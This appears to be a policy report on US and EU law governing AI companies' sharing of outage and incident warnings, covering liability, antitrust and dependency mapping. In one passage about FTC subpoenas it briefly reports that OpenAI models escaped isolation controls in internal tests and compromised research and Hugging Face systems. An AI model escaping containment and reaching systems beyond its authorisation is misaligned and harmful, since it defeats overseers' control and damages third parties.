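A firm's frank statements about a failure can be used against it in court. After CrowdStrike's faulty update of July 2024, the company's president said publicly that it had done something "horribly wrong". Delta Air Lines sued, and in May 2025 a Georgia judge cited that remark when allowing most of the suit to go ahead.

Private documents can also end up in court, because each side in an American lawsuit has to hand over relevant documents during a stage called discovery. After a data breach at the bank Capital One, customers sued, and in 2020 a federal court ordered the bank to give them a security company's report on the causes. The court noted that the bank had sent copies to about 50 employees and four regulators, which weakened its argument that it had commissioned the report for its lawyers.

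Three federal laws offer some protection: the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, CIRCIA (the 2022 reporting law that still lacks its detailed rule), and the 2002 law behind the Protected Critical Infrastructure Information (PCII) program.

| What the firm fears | Example | Protection in US law |
|---|---|---|
| Customer lawsuits | A customer sues over a warning that mentions its systems | The 2015 Act bars suits over the sharing, but not over the failure itself |
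| Discovery | A customer's lawyers demand the incident report | CIRCIA keeps reports to the government out of evidence; the 2015 Act preserves legal privilege |
| Securities claims | Investors allege that the firm hid problems it was describing to its peers | Nothing specific |
| Public-records requests | A journalist asks an agency for the firm's report | All three laws, and California's SB 53 for the incidents it covers |
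| Penalties based on the firm's own report | A regulator fines the firm for what it admitted | The 2015 Act and CIRCIA limit how regulators may use the information |

The lack of protection against securities claims is probably right. If a company tells investors that its service is reliable while its engineers privately warn other firms that it isn't, the company should correct what it told the investors.

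### The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015

People often call this law CISA 2015, which is easy to confuse with CISA, the agency that receives much of the information. The law allows companies, nonprofits, and state and local governments to share cyber threat indicators and defensive measures, such as a rule for blocking an attack, with one another or with the federal government. They must share for a cybersecurity purpose and must first remove any personal information that they know is unrelated to the threat. Sharing is voluntary, and the Act does not require a firm that receives a warning to act on it.

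A firm that follows these rules gets several protections, besides an exemption from antitrust law:

- Courts must promptly dismiss lawsuits against it for sharing or receiving the information. When it shares with the federal government, it generally has to use a Homeland Security channel such as Automated Indicator Sharing. A bank that phones the FBI instead may not have this protection.
- Federal and state agencies cannot release the information under public-records laws.
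- Sending the information to the federal government doesn't waive trade-secret protection or legal privilege, the rule that keeps a lawyer's advice out of court.
- Agencies may not use the information to regulate the firm's lawful activities, including through enforcement. They may use it to help write cybersecurity rules.

These protections are narrower than they look. A customer who lost money in a breach can still sue over it. The limit on regulators covers only "lawful" activities, but a firm that fears a fine usually fears that it broke a rule. The Act also leaves private contracts in force, so a tenant that promised to keep a data center's problems confidential cannot be sure the Act would protect it if it disclosed them.

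The Act's reach depends mostly on its definitions, which are now in U.S. Code's *Definitions* (2024). A cybersecurity threat is an action on or through an information system that could lead to "an unauthorized effort to adversely impact" its security, availability, confidentiality or integrity. A cyber threat indicator is information necessary to describe or identify such things as an attacker's probing, a way of defeating a security control, a security vulnerability or the harm that an incident caused.

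### Does the Act cover a cooling failure?

Suppose a pump breaks in a data center that several AI companies share, and one tenant writes to the others: "Cooling has failed in hall 2. Our chips will shut down in about 20 minutes. Move your traffic if you can." An outage center would want this kind of warning.

The message mentions a loss of availability, but it does not describe a cybersecurity threat because it involves no unauthorized effort. The same is true if a technician caused the failure by entering the wrong temperature. The technician would have acted through an information system, since the definition includes industrial control systems, but with permission and without intending harm.

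The tenant's lawyer could try other items on the list of indicators. One is a security vulnerability, which is a feature that could help someone defeat a security control. The lack of a spare pump doesn't count, because security controls guard against unauthorized efforts and a spare pump guards against breakdowns. The lawyer might also argue that the message describes harm from an "incident". As in CIRCIA, an incident has to occur "without lawful authority", and the lawyer could say the pump's failure qualifies because nobody authorized it.

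That reading is strained, and it would not be enough by itself, because the sender must also have a cybersecurity purpose, which means protecting systems or information from a cybersecurity threat or a security vulnerability. The tenant is protecting them from heat, so the Act almost certainly does not cover the warning, although small changes to the facts would bring it under the Act.

| Message | Does the Act cover it? | Reason |
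|---|---|---|
| "A pump has failed and hall 2 is overheating." | No | No unauthorized effort and no security flaw |
| "Hall 2 is overheating. The pumps received shutdown commands that nobody here sent." | Probably | The facts suggest an attack |
| "The pump controller accepts commands without a password." | Yes | A security vulnerability, even if nobody has used it |
| "We have traced the commands to our own maintenance script." | Probably not | It was an accident after all |

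A false alarm about an attack therefore has better legal protection than the message that corrects it. This also gives lawyers a reason to mention a possible attack in every outage notice, which would make the notices less useful.

Sending the original warning is still legal. A true statement about a broken pump is hard to sue over, and the main risk is probably a confidentiality clause in the tenant's contract. But the tenant has only 20 minutes, and the company's lawyer could approve the warning much faster if a statute plainly covered it.

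### Two lapses and a third deadline

Congress set the Act to expire after ten years, and it lapsed on 30 September 2025, just as the federal government shut down for lack of funding. The law that reopened the government on 12 November renewed the Act through 30 January 2026, according to Inside Privacy's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Reauthorized Through January 2026*. The Act lapsed again for a few days, until a funding law of 3 February extended it to 30 September 2026. A stopgap law of 2 September extended it to 11 December 2026.

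Firms may still share information during a lapse. During the first one, the law firm Mayer Brown (2025) explained that the protections continue to cover information shared before the expiry but not new exchanges.

It is less clear whether the extensions protect information firms shared during the gaps. *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September*, a commentary from the law firm Wiley, describes the February extension as retroactive to 30 September 2025. But Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026), citing CISA's guidance, lists both gaps as periods without protection. Either way, a firm deciding in October 2025 whether to send a warning could not have known what Congress would do later.

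The protections have support in both parties, and the dispute in the Senate is mainly about online speech. Rand Paul, the Republican who chairs the Homeland Security Committee, will not accept a long renewal without an amendment to stop federal officials from pressing social media companies to restrict speech. He objects to past work on online disinformation by CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency. Gary Peters, the committee's senior Democrat, has sponsored two bills to extend the Act through fiscal 2035 and calls Paul "the impediment", according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026). The Trump administration's cyber officials also want an extension without added conditions.

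Supporters hope to extend the Act through the annual defense bill, which Congress has passed every year for decades. The House version would extend the Act for ten years, but the Senate version would not, according to *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law* (Starks, 2026). On 1 November, 35 business groups asked the negotiators to keep the House's language. The dispute was still unresolved on 23 November. Congress could pass another short extension or leave the matter to the new Congress in January, when the committee may have a different chair.

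### What firms did during the lapses

Some experts expected the first lapse to be a disaster. Baker McKenzie's *CISA Liability Protections Terminate* cites a former Defense Department adviser's prediction that sharing would "almost cease to exist overnight".

Sharing seems to have slowed instead. Two weeks into the lapse, Axios' *Cyber threat information-sharing slows as lawyers get involved* (2025) reported that companies were sending the government threat information more slowly because they were consulting their lawyers more. According to FDD (2026), a Washington think tank, some companies said they would continue sharing and others would not commit. The Department of Homeland Security said it would keep its sharing platform running. Computer Weekly later judged that the effect on real-world sharing had been limited.

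Michael Daniel leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, whose member companies share threat information. He told Roll Call in October 2026 that he had not seen "too much change", but he thought the uncertainty might have discouraged new organizations from starting.

This evidence is thin, because none of these accounts compares the number of messages sent before and after the protections lapsed. Traffic on the government's exchange wouldn't settle the question either, since most of its indicators come from government agencies, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026). One lapse lasted six weeks and the other a few days, and a firm that expected a renewal had little reason to end its sharing arrangements. Daniel mostly sees companies that had already decided to share, and they would probably be the last to stop.

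Still, the lapses count against the idea that firms share only because the law protects them. Legal protection may matter more to firms considering sharing for the first time. AI companies have little experience sharing outage information with rivals, so they resemble the newcomers Daniel worried about. Experts whom the Government Accountability Office consulted for *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) named insufficient data sharing as a key challenge. According to Bureaucracy Times, they also thought that uncertainty about liability made firms reluctant to volunteer information about AI tools.

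Daniel wants Congress to renew the Act for a few years and update it for AI in the meantime. He thinks the current definitions could already cover much of what is needed, but would add terms such as distillation attacks, in which someone copies a model by training another on its answers. The Congressional Research Service discusses extending the definitions to newer targets and methods of attack. These changes would help with attacks on AI services, but would not cover failures that no attacker caused, such as a broken pump.

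### How four other laws compare

The PCII program is older than the 2015 Act and has no expiry date. A firm sends information to CISA with a written statement asking for protection. If the information qualifies, agencies cannot release it under public-records laws, and an official who knowingly leaks it can go to prison for up to a year. If the firm submitted it in good faith, neither the government nor a private party can use the submission directly in a civil case without the firm's consent. They can still use the same facts if they obtain them another way.

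A cooling failure comes closer to qualifying. The definition of critical infrastructure information includes past operational problems and repairs, which would describe a broken pump. But the problem has to relate to the "interference, compromise, or incapacitation" of a system, and an earlier clause ties those words to attacks "or other similar conduct". A report on how well the site's cooling could withstand sabotage would fit the definition better. PCII is also poorly suited to emergencies, because it protects what a firm sends to the government but not what it sends to the other tenants.

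CIRCIA's protections are stronger in court. Nobody can sue a company merely for submitting a required report. The report and any drafts written only to prepare it are also kept out of discovery and evidence, though the company's ordinary logs and emails are not. Government bodies may not use information obtained solely from the report to regulate the company, unless they accept such reports in place of the ones they require. But CIRCIA would probably not apply to an accidental outage, and its definition of a cyber incident also excludes near misses, which threaten a system without harming it (U.S. Code).

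The AI laws mainly offer confidentiality. SB 53 exempts developers' incident reports from California's public-records law, and the state will publish anonymized summaries once a year. The law gives no immunity from lawsuits and does not prevent the attorney general from using a report in an enforcement case. Under the EU's AI Act, authorities must protect trade secrets and other confidential information, and may ask only for data they strictly need. They can also investigate and fine the companies that report to them.

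| Law | Who receives the information | Public-records requests | Lawsuits | Use by regulators | Does it cover a broken pump? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 Act | Other firms or the government | Exempt | No suits over the sharing | Not against lawful activities | No |
| PCII | CISA | Exempt | No direct use in civil cases | No direct use in civil cases | Arguably |
| CIRCIA | CISA | Exempt | No suits over the report, which also stays out of evidence | Not if the report is the only source, with one exception | Probably not |
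| SB 53 | California's Office of Emergency Services | Exempt | No protection | No protection | No |
| EU AI Act | National authorities or the AI Office | Officials must protect confidential information | No protection | No protection | Normally no |

An engineer at an AI company who warns other companies about an ordinary outage has no clear statutory protection in the United States, even while the 2015 Act is in force.

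### The FTC's demands for incident documents

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive business practices, including false claims about safety. In mid-October 2026 it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI in a consumer-protection investigation that began that summer. It reportedly wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026). Later that month the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said people at other AI companies had received similar demands (Axios, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*, 2026). Anthropic said the investigation could bring significant costs and changes to how it designs its models.

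None of the laws above would do much to stop such a demand. EconoTimes reports that in July 2026, OpenAI's models got past isolation controls during internal security tests and compromised parts of the company's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. If OpenAI had sent CISA a list of the internet addresses involved, as threat indicators, the FTC could not have used that list to regulate OpenAI's lawful activities. But it could still have subpoenaed the engineers' internal account of the event, because the Act protects only what a company shares under it.

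Companies have an incentive to investigate failures superficially, because a thorough investigation produces more documents that a regulator can demand. They can't avoid written records entirely, since engineers need them to fix their systems. But company lawyers may press for shorter reports, or for phone calls instead of emails, and the engineers would then have less to share.

The FTC has a good reason to ask, though, because customers can't check a company's safety claims, and comparing those claims with internal records is the obvious way to find a false one. Federal law also exempts documents from public-records requests if the FTC obtained them by subpoena, so journalists and rivals do not automatically get to read them.

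The White House's AI task force has nearly the opposite aim. It wants companies to disclose attacks without worrying about legal consequences. By mid-November, it had discussed approaches but had not adopted any new protection.

### Protecting the warning but not the failure

Critics of safe harbors argue that immunity lets companies escape the consequences of their mistakes, and that confidentiality keeps customers from learning which suppliers are unreliable. Defenders reply that firms without protection will stay silent, so customers would learn no more and other firms would lose a warning.

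Both arguments can be right because they apply to different things. Suppose, using guessed figures, that a tenant's warning would save other firms $2 million but earn the tenant only $50,000 in goodwill. If sending it adds a 2% chance of losing a $10 million lawsuit, the expected cost is $200,000, so the tenant stays silent. A rule that prevents the warning from being used in court might reduce that added chance to 0.2% and the expected cost to $20,000, in which case the tenant would send the warning.

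Suppose the data center's owner can buy a spare pump for $300,000 that lowers the chance of a failure costing customers $10 million by five percentage points. On average, the pump would prevent $500,000 in harm. An owner who has to compensate the customers will buy it, but an owner with complete immunity may not. A sensible law would therefore protect the owner for giving the warning but still hold the owner liable for the failure.

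Federal laws mostly protect a company's warning but not the documents behind it, much as aviation keeps reports confidential but still investigates accidents. This distinction can be hard to maintain in practice. If the protection also covered those documents, a company could send its most embarrassing files to a sharing center and then refuse to produce them in court. CIRCIA avoids this by protecting only records that a company created solely for the report. That is a good rule to copy, although a plaintiff's lawyers may learn from a warning which ordinary records to request.

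Privacy is a more serious objection to sharing information about attacks than about outages. When Congress debated the 2015 Act, opponents feared that companies would pass customers' data to the government without consequences. Recent inspector general reviews have not found that anyone shared personal information in violation of the Act, according to the Congressional Research Service. This is only partly reassuring for AI, because an agent's logs could contain a lot of users' private text that someone considers relevant to a threat. But a warning about a broken pump doesn't need any personal information, and a law on outages could exclude it.

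Congress could add accidental failures to the 2015 Act or write a short separate law. The law would only need to protect truthful warnings about a failure that may affect other organizations, whatever the cause, and corrections to earlier warnings. It should not protect statements that the sender knows are false or affect customers' claims over the outage itself. Congress could also reasonably limit the protection to companies that promptly tell affected customers the service has failed, so that a company could not claim it for warning peers in confidence while its status page reported no problem.

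## What competitors may tell each other under antitrust law

The engineers who could best explain an AI outage to one another often work for competing companies. Antitrust law limits what competitors may tell each other, and company lawyers sometimes cite it as a reason to share nothing. The limits mainly concern prices, customers and business plans. A warning that a data center has lost power is almost certainly legal, though no American statute clearly protects it.

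### Why sharing information can be illegal

Competitors can keep prices high without agreeing on a price, just by telling each other what they charge. Suppose a hospital group pays inference host A $10 million a year, and host B could serve it at a cost of $6 million. If B quietly offers $9 million, it may win the customer and make $3 million a year. But if the two hosts routinely tell each other about their offers, A will match the price at once and B will gain nothing. B will probably stop making such offers, and the hospitals will keep paying $10 million.

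The main American rule is Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890, which prohibits agreements "in restraint of trade". *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) describes the two standards courts apply. Courts treat some agreements, such as fixing prices or dividing up a market, as illegal per se, or automatically. A company can't defend a price-fixing agreement by showing that the prices were reasonable. Courts judge most other agreements under the rule of reason, which weighs the benefits to competition against the harm. Under either standard, customers who overpaid can sue for three times their losses.

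Three court decisions show how these standards apply to exchanging information. In *Container Corp.* (1969), companies that made about 90% of the cardboard boxes shipped from plants in the southeastern US asked one another what price they had last charged or quoted a particular customer. They had not agreed to stick to any price, and prices were drifting down. The Supreme Court still found a violation. The industry had few large sellers and a uniform product, and the Court thought the exchanges kept prices from falling further.

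In *Gypsum* (1978), plasterboard makers had phoned competitors to check the prices they were offering customers. The Supreme Court said that such exchanges are not automatically illegal, since they can make a market more competitive. It said courts should consider the industry's structure and the kind of information exchanged, and that exchanging current prices is the riskiest.

In *Todd v. Exxon* (2001), an employee accused 14 oil companies of sharing detailed salary data to hold down pay. A federal appeals court let the case go ahead without deciding whether they had done so. The court was more concerned about information that was current, specific and not public. A consultant had combined the companies' data, but some of the figures allegedly covered as few as three companies.

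The AI industry has some of the features that worried these courts, since a few large companies sell services that customers can often substitute for one another. But an outage warning is very different from a price list because it describes broken equipment, is usually out of date by the next day, and repeats some information already on a public status page.

The EU's equivalent is Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. It prohibits agreements and "concerted practices", a looser form of coordination, if their object or effect is to restrict competition. In 2009 the EU's top court held that a single meeting may break the law, in a case about five Dutch mobile phone companies that had discussed cutting their payments to dealers. Article 101 exempts agreements that bring benefits, give consumers a fair share of them, restrict competition no more than necessary and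 don't eliminate it. Fines can reach 10% of a company's worldwide turnover. An engineer who hears a rival's pricing plans on an outage call should object and hang up, because staying silent can look like acceptance.

### Which outage messages are risky

The table sorts what an AI provider might tell a competitor during an outage. The risk ratings are judgments based on the cases above, and they assume the provider shares the information only to deal with the outage.

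| Item | Example | Antitrust risk | Safer version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | "Our API has been failing since 14:05." | Very low | None needed |
| Region | "Only requests through Oregon are failing." | Very low | None needed |
| Cause | "A network update deleted our routes." | Low | Leave out unreleased products |
| Supplier | "Those machines belong to a company we rent from." | Low, unless it reveals costs | Name the supplier and site, not the contract terms |
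| Spare capacity | "30% of our chips are idle." | Moderate to high | Tell a neutral coordinator whether the company can help |
| Customer names | "These six hospitals have lost service." | High | "Some hospitals have lost service." |
| Release plans | "This will push our next model back to March." | High | "We have paused a software update." |
| Prices | "We're giving customers a 10% credit." | Very high | Don't share |

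Spare capacity is the hardest item because engineers need to know whether another provider can take extra traffic, but the same information can affect prices. A company that knows its rivals have no idle chips can raise its prices more safely because those rivals can't easily take its customers.

Engineers may discuss prices without realizing it. Customers usually ask for compensation after an outage, and two providers with the same failed supplier might naturally compare what they plan to offer. A credit is a price cut, so an agreement to limit credits would be price-fixing.

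A conversation about an outage can also turn into an agreement about what to do. If a cloud company keeps failing, each customer can decide on its own to leave, but if customers agree to stop buying from it, that is a boycott, and courts treat some boycotts as illegal per se. A provider that is short of chips can suspend its free accounts, but it should not agree with its rivals that they will all do so. A good rule for engineers is to exchange facts and let each company decide separately how to respond.

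### Safeguards

American lawyers long relied on a 1996 policy for the health industry known as Statement 6. It set out conditions under which the antitrust agencies would normally not challenge hospitals and doctors for exchanging price and cost information. A third party had to collect the data, which had to be more than three months old. Each published figure had to combine data from at least five providers, none of which could account for more than 25% of the figure, and it had to be impossible for readers to work out any one provider's prices. The agencies withdrew the policy in 2023. An antitrust expert quoted in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026) wants it restored, and says that many lawyers had used it across a broad range of industries.

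Those conditions don't suit a live outage. A market with four main AI providers couldn't meet the requirement of five, and a warning that arrives three months late is useless. But delay and aggregation make warnings safer mostly by hiding prices and costs, which a warning shouldn't contain anyway. The conditions are better suited to a yearly report on, for example, how much capacity providers keep in reserve.

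Aggregation also works poorly with few companies, because each can subtract its own figure from the total. If a sharing center announces that three providers have a total of 60,000 spare chips, a provider with 10,000 knows that the other two have 50,000 between them.

A neutral intermediary can avoid this by giving the information to the customer instead of the competitors. If an ambulance service lost its AI provider, the center could privately ask the other three providers whether they had spare capacity, and give the ambulance service the name of one that did. The providers would not need to learn anything about each other's capacity. But an intermediary doesn't make every exchange legal. The oil companies in *Todd* used a consultant, and a center that passed prices between competitors would create the same problem as if they had shared the prices directly.

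Many trade groups have a lawyer at their meetings to stop discussions that stray into prices or plans. This would work well for a sharing center's scheduled meetings, but it isn't practical for an emergency in the middle of the night. For emergencies, lawyers could approve a short form in advance and review a log of the messages afterward. Keeping salespeople off the calls would also help, since an engineer who doesn't set prices can't easily use a rival's information to set them.

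### What the authorities have promised

In the US, the Justice Department and the FTC enforce antitrust law. A company can ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which states whether the department intends to challenge a particular plan. The Electric Power Research Institute asked about a plan to exchange information on cyberattacks, including attacks in progress. In 2000 the department said it did not intend to act, according to Next TV's *DOJ*.

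In 2014, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission found that some firms still hesitated to share threat information because their lawyers had warned them about antitrust law. The agencies responded with a joint policy statement saying that properly designed sharing was "not likely to raise antitrust concerns" (Crowell & Moring's *DOJ and FTC State that Antitrust is Not a Roadblock* (2014)). They reasoned that threat information is usually technical and limited in scope, unlike prices, output or business plans (summarized in the Benton Institute's *Justice Department, Federal Trade Commission Issue Antitrust Policy Statement*). Cadwalader's *DOJ and FTC Release Joint Antitrust Policy Statement* (2014) notes that the agencies still expected safeguards to keep sensitive commercial information out.

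The statement was about cyberattacks, but its reasoning applies equally well to accidents. A report that a company's routes have disappeared is just as technical as a report that an address is attacking it, and neither helps anyone set a price. The main limit of a policy statement or a business review letter is that it describes only what the federal agencies intend to do, so customers and state authorities can still sue.

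Congress provided a stronger assurance in the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. Under the act, private companies do not violate antitrust law when they exchange threat indicators or defensive measures for cybersecurity purposes, or help one another prevent, investigate or limit the effects of a cybersecurity threat. The exemption also applies to state antitrust laws that are consistent with the federal ones. It does not permit price-fixing or boycotts, or exchanges of prices, costs, customer lists or plans for future competition.

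Like the rest of the Act, this exemption doesn't cover accidents such as a broken cooling pump, and it will lapse on 11 December unless Congress renews it. Without the exemption, a warning can still be legal. A court would judge it under the ordinary antitrust rules, and a plaintiff would have trouble explaining how news of a broken pump harmed competition.

### The missing guidelines

From 2000 to 2024, companies could also consult the agencies' Antitrust Guidelines for Collaborations Among Competitors, which explained how the agencies would analyze joint projects and described "safety zones" in which a challenge was unlikely. The agencies withdrew the guidelines in December 2024. Mondaq's *The FTC and DOJ Seek Public Comment on Antitrust Guidance* reports that the agencies considered them outdated in light of later court decisions and advances in computer science and economics. According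 to Mondaq's *FTC and DOJ Request Public Comments*, the agencies did not replace the guidelines and encouraged businesses to consult the statutes and case law instead.

Andrew Ferguson, who now chairs the FTC, voted against the withdrawal when he was a commissioner. In February 2026 the two agencies asked the public what new guidelines should cover, with comments due by 24 April. The FTC listed information and data sharing among the possible topics. Several groups, including the research organization RAND, asked for guidance on AI security. In July, PYMNTS reported that technology and cybersecurity companies were among those expected to benefit from clearer rules. The agencies do not seem to have published a draft by early December.

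The withdrawal probably matters less for outages than for joint research or joint products. The old guidelines were generic, and their main safety zone covered only groups with a combined market share of 20% or less. A group that included OpenAI, Google and Anthropic would have been too large to qualify. Still, a company lawyer who has to answer quickly would rather cite a government document than a court decision like *Gypsum*.

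The agencies can also act faster. The law firm Pillsbury notes that during the COVID-19 pandemic they issued a joint statement approving some kinds of cooperation needed to protect public health, such as distributing critical supplies. They promised to answer companies' pandemic-related questions within about a week. A similar response time would help companies plan for the next AI outage but would be too slow during one.

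### The dispute over slowing AI development

In 2026 the public argument about antitrust and AI has mostly been about whether AI companies may agree to delay or limit the development of their most advanced systems, as some want to be able to do, rather than about sharing information on failures. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging restraint, and the heads of OpenAI and SpaceXAI quickly supported it.

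An agreement to delay a model raises much harder legal questions than a warning does. A warning leaves each company free to decide what to do, while an agreement gives customers less than competition would have given them. Felstead points out that courts could easily treat a joint pause as a restriction on output, a classic antitrust violation. The companies could argue that they were acting for safety, but that argument has failed before. In 1978 a professional society claimed that its ban on competitive bidding by engineers protected the public from unsafe buildings, and the Supreme Court rejected the claim because it would not accept that competition itself was dangerous.

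Congress is considering a bill that covers both activities. Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced the U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) on 23 July. The bill lists six kinds of AI security risk, including theft of a model by a hostile country, help with building weapons, and loss of human control. It treats the two activities differently:

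- Companies could share information about a listed risk, or help one another with it, without telling the government. They could not exchange prices or costs.
- Companies could agree to delay or limit the development or release of AI, but would first have to notify the Justice Department in writing. They would not need its approval.

In both cases a company would have to act in good faith, and no more than an insubstantial part of its conduct could serve another purpose. If someone sued, the company would have to prove this. Companies that receive information would need internal controls to prevent its use for anything else. The Justice Department could ask a court to stop the conduct if the companies failed to prove their case, or if the conduct was likely to increase the risks overall.

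The bill would do little to help competitors share information about outages. The closest item on its list is the potential for AI to disrupt critical infrastructure in a way that is likely to have a significant effect on security or on national public health or safety. If ambulance dispatchers across several states depended on one model and it failed, a lawyer could argue that a warning about the failure qualified. A warning about an ordinary ChatGPT outage wouldn't qualify, and one about an outage caused by a broken pump might not either, because the pump, not the AI, would have caused the disruption.

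The case for the bill is about time. In Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, Schnabel and Crane argue that AI companies may have to respond to a new danger within days, while a business review often takes months. They also argue that new guidelines would not be enough, because guidelines don't stop private lawsuits. Their main example is Chinese companies copying American models through distillation. No single American company can see the whole pattern, so they would need to compare suspicious accounts. (The authors worked on an earlier version of the proposal and advised the sponsors, so they are advocates for it.)

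Critics suspect that the companies are more interested in protection from competition than in safety. The Trump administration called AI companies' bid for a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown "moat-digging", meaning an attempt to keep new competitors out, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Ferguson has also questioned the sincerity of companies that ask for both safety regulation and antitrust exemptions, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption a "ruse".

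This suspicion is reasonable for a slowdown, since companies that are already ahead could gain if everyone agreed to stop. It makes much less sense for outage warnings, because a small inference host would benefit from hearing about a failed data center at least as much as OpenAI would, provided the group sharing the warnings admits small companies.

Others think existing law is good enough. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, said in September that his company had been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks and saw no need for an antitrust waiver, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026). Evan Miller, a lawyer at V&E, argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that the companies already have several ways to cooperate, with different degrees of protection and oversight.

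Most of the antitrust experts consulted for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) also opposed an exemption, although many wanted guidance or prompt business review letters. One warned that industries have long set anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. The experts were asked about slowing or coordinating the release of new AI, so if even that needs no exemption, an outage warning presumably doesn't either.

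The bill's prospects are uncertain. Claims Journal reported on 15 September that lawmakers had added it to the annual defense bill. Two days later, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) described a narrow exemption that senators had secured earlier in the year, which suggests that its place in the defense bill was no longer safe.

### How much do the law and the fear of it deter sharing?

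Antitrust law itself probably prevents very little useful sharing about outages. Engineers need to know an outage's status, region, cause and supplier, and sharing these facts carries little legal risk. Network engineers at competing companies have discussed failures on mailing lists for decades, and no American court seems to have punished companies for warning each other about an outage. The law forbids some things that might help in an emergency, such as a joint decision to stop using an unreliable supplier, but each company can usually protect itself without agreeing with the others.

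Fear of the law is a bigger obstacle, though it is hard to say how big. The clearest evidence is testimony from Chris Meserole, director of the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body whose members agreed in 2025 to share some security information. Schnabel and Crane quote him as saying that members had taken "a fairly conservative approach" to even discussing how to identify distillation. The members had not discussed how to counter it at all.

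That testimony may overstate the problem for outages. Countering distillation could mean agreeing on which customers to refuse, which looks like a boycott, so the lawyers had good reason to be careful. Reporting a failed data center involves no such agreement. Companies and supporters of an exemption are also the ones who describe the fear most often. Office of Senator Banks (2026) quotes an advocate of the bill who says that once companies have legal protection, "they lose the excuse for staying silent". The advocate seems to concede that companies sometimes use antitrust as a cover for other motives, such as not wanting customers to know how often a service fails.

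But even an exaggerated fear can stop a warning, because a message that takes a lawyer three hours to approve is useless in a two-hour outage. The sponsors' summary of the bill adds a little to this fear. The Office of Senator Schiff's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act One Pager* (2026) correctly says that current law permits sharing information about cyber threats but has no equivalent protection for AI threats, which a cautious reader could take to mean that sharing information about AI is forbidden.

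The easiest remedy would be for a sharing center to request one business review letter before it opens. The letter could cover a standing set of rules, including the form engineers fill in, the topics they must avoid and the intermediary's role. The review might take months, but companies would wait once, not during every outage. The Electric Power Research Institute's letter is a good precedent because it covered attacks in progress. The agencies could also add a sentence to their new guidelines confirming that technical information about accidental failures gets the same treatment as information about attacks. Neither step would bind European authorities, so the center would need separate advice on Article 101 before admitting members who compete in Europe.

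## Mapping who depends on whom: lessons from the 2008 financial crisis

An engineer who is free to warn other companies still has to know which ones to warn. A supervisor who hears that a data center has failed has the same problem, because nobody has a full map of which banks rely on which AI suppliers. In 2008, financial authorities similarly did not know who would lose money if a large bank failed. They have worked since then to find out, and they now use much the same method to track technology suppliers.

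### What authorities could not see in September 2008

The investment bank Lehman Brothers filed for bankruptcy on 15 September 2008 with $639 billion in assets. It consisted of almost 3,000 legal entities in about 50 countries and had more than 900,000 derivatives, which are contracts whose value depends on something else, such as a share price or whether a company repays its debts. A hedge fund might have lent money to the parent in New York, left securities with the broker in London and traded derivatives with another subsidiary. Each had its own assets and insolvency proceedings. If the fund's systems listed them as "Lehman Bros", "LBIE" and a customer number, someone had to work out by hand how much the whole group owed the fund.

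Outsiders also did not know who had insured Lehman's debt. Investors can buy such insurance through a derivative called a credit default swap, and some estimates put the swaps on Lehman at $400 billion. DTCC, a company that kept records of most of these trades, already had more reassuring data but did not announce it until 11 October, nearly four weeks after Lehman failed. Its database held only $72 billion of swaps on Lehman. Most sellers had also bought protection from someone else, so the amounts largely cancelled out. When the swaps settled on 21 October, the sellers paid a net total of $5.2 billion.

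A unit of the insurer AIG had sold credit default swaps on more than $500 billion of debt, mostly to banks. The contracts required AIG to hand over cash if that debt lost value or AIG's credit rating fell. Each bank knew only about its own contracts with AIG. State regulators oversaw AIG's insurance companies and a regulator of savings banks oversaw the parent, but none of them had a clear picture of the whole company. On 16 September the Federal Reserve agreed to lend AIG up to $85 billion.

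Many countries had credit registries, which record what a borrower owes to different banks, but these did not cover the web of derivatives.

### The Data Gaps Initiative

In 2009 the G20, a group of large economies, asked the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the Financial Stability Board (FSB) what information had been missing. Their report that October made 20 recommendations. The FSB and the IMF called data gaps an inevitable consequence of how markets and institutions develop, and this applies just as well to AI suppliers. In a slide presentation, the IMF grouped the gaps into four areas, the first being the build-up of risk in the financial sector.

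The resulting program, the Data Gaps Initiative, has had three phases, the first of which ran until 2015. Its most relevant product is a data hub that the Bank for International Settlements, a bank for central banks, opened in 2013. The hub collects data on the largest banks' biggest exposures to one another, so participating authorities can see who would lose most if one of those banks failed.

The FSB's progress report *The Financial Crisis and Information Gaps* (2015) describes significant progress but a growing need for more detailed data. The second phase was supposed to take about five years. The FSB (2022) announced in June 2022 that this phase was complete, almost 14 years after Lehman failed. The third phase has 14 recommendations on climate change, household wealth, financial technology and access to data, but none covers dependence on technology suppliers.

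The initiative's main weakness for this purpose is that it mostly produces statistics. A country can publish excellent totals for its banks' foreign lending without knowing which bank lent to which company. The hub does have names, but only a few authorities can use it. It also covers only the largest banks, so it would have missed AIG, which was an insurer.

### One code for each company

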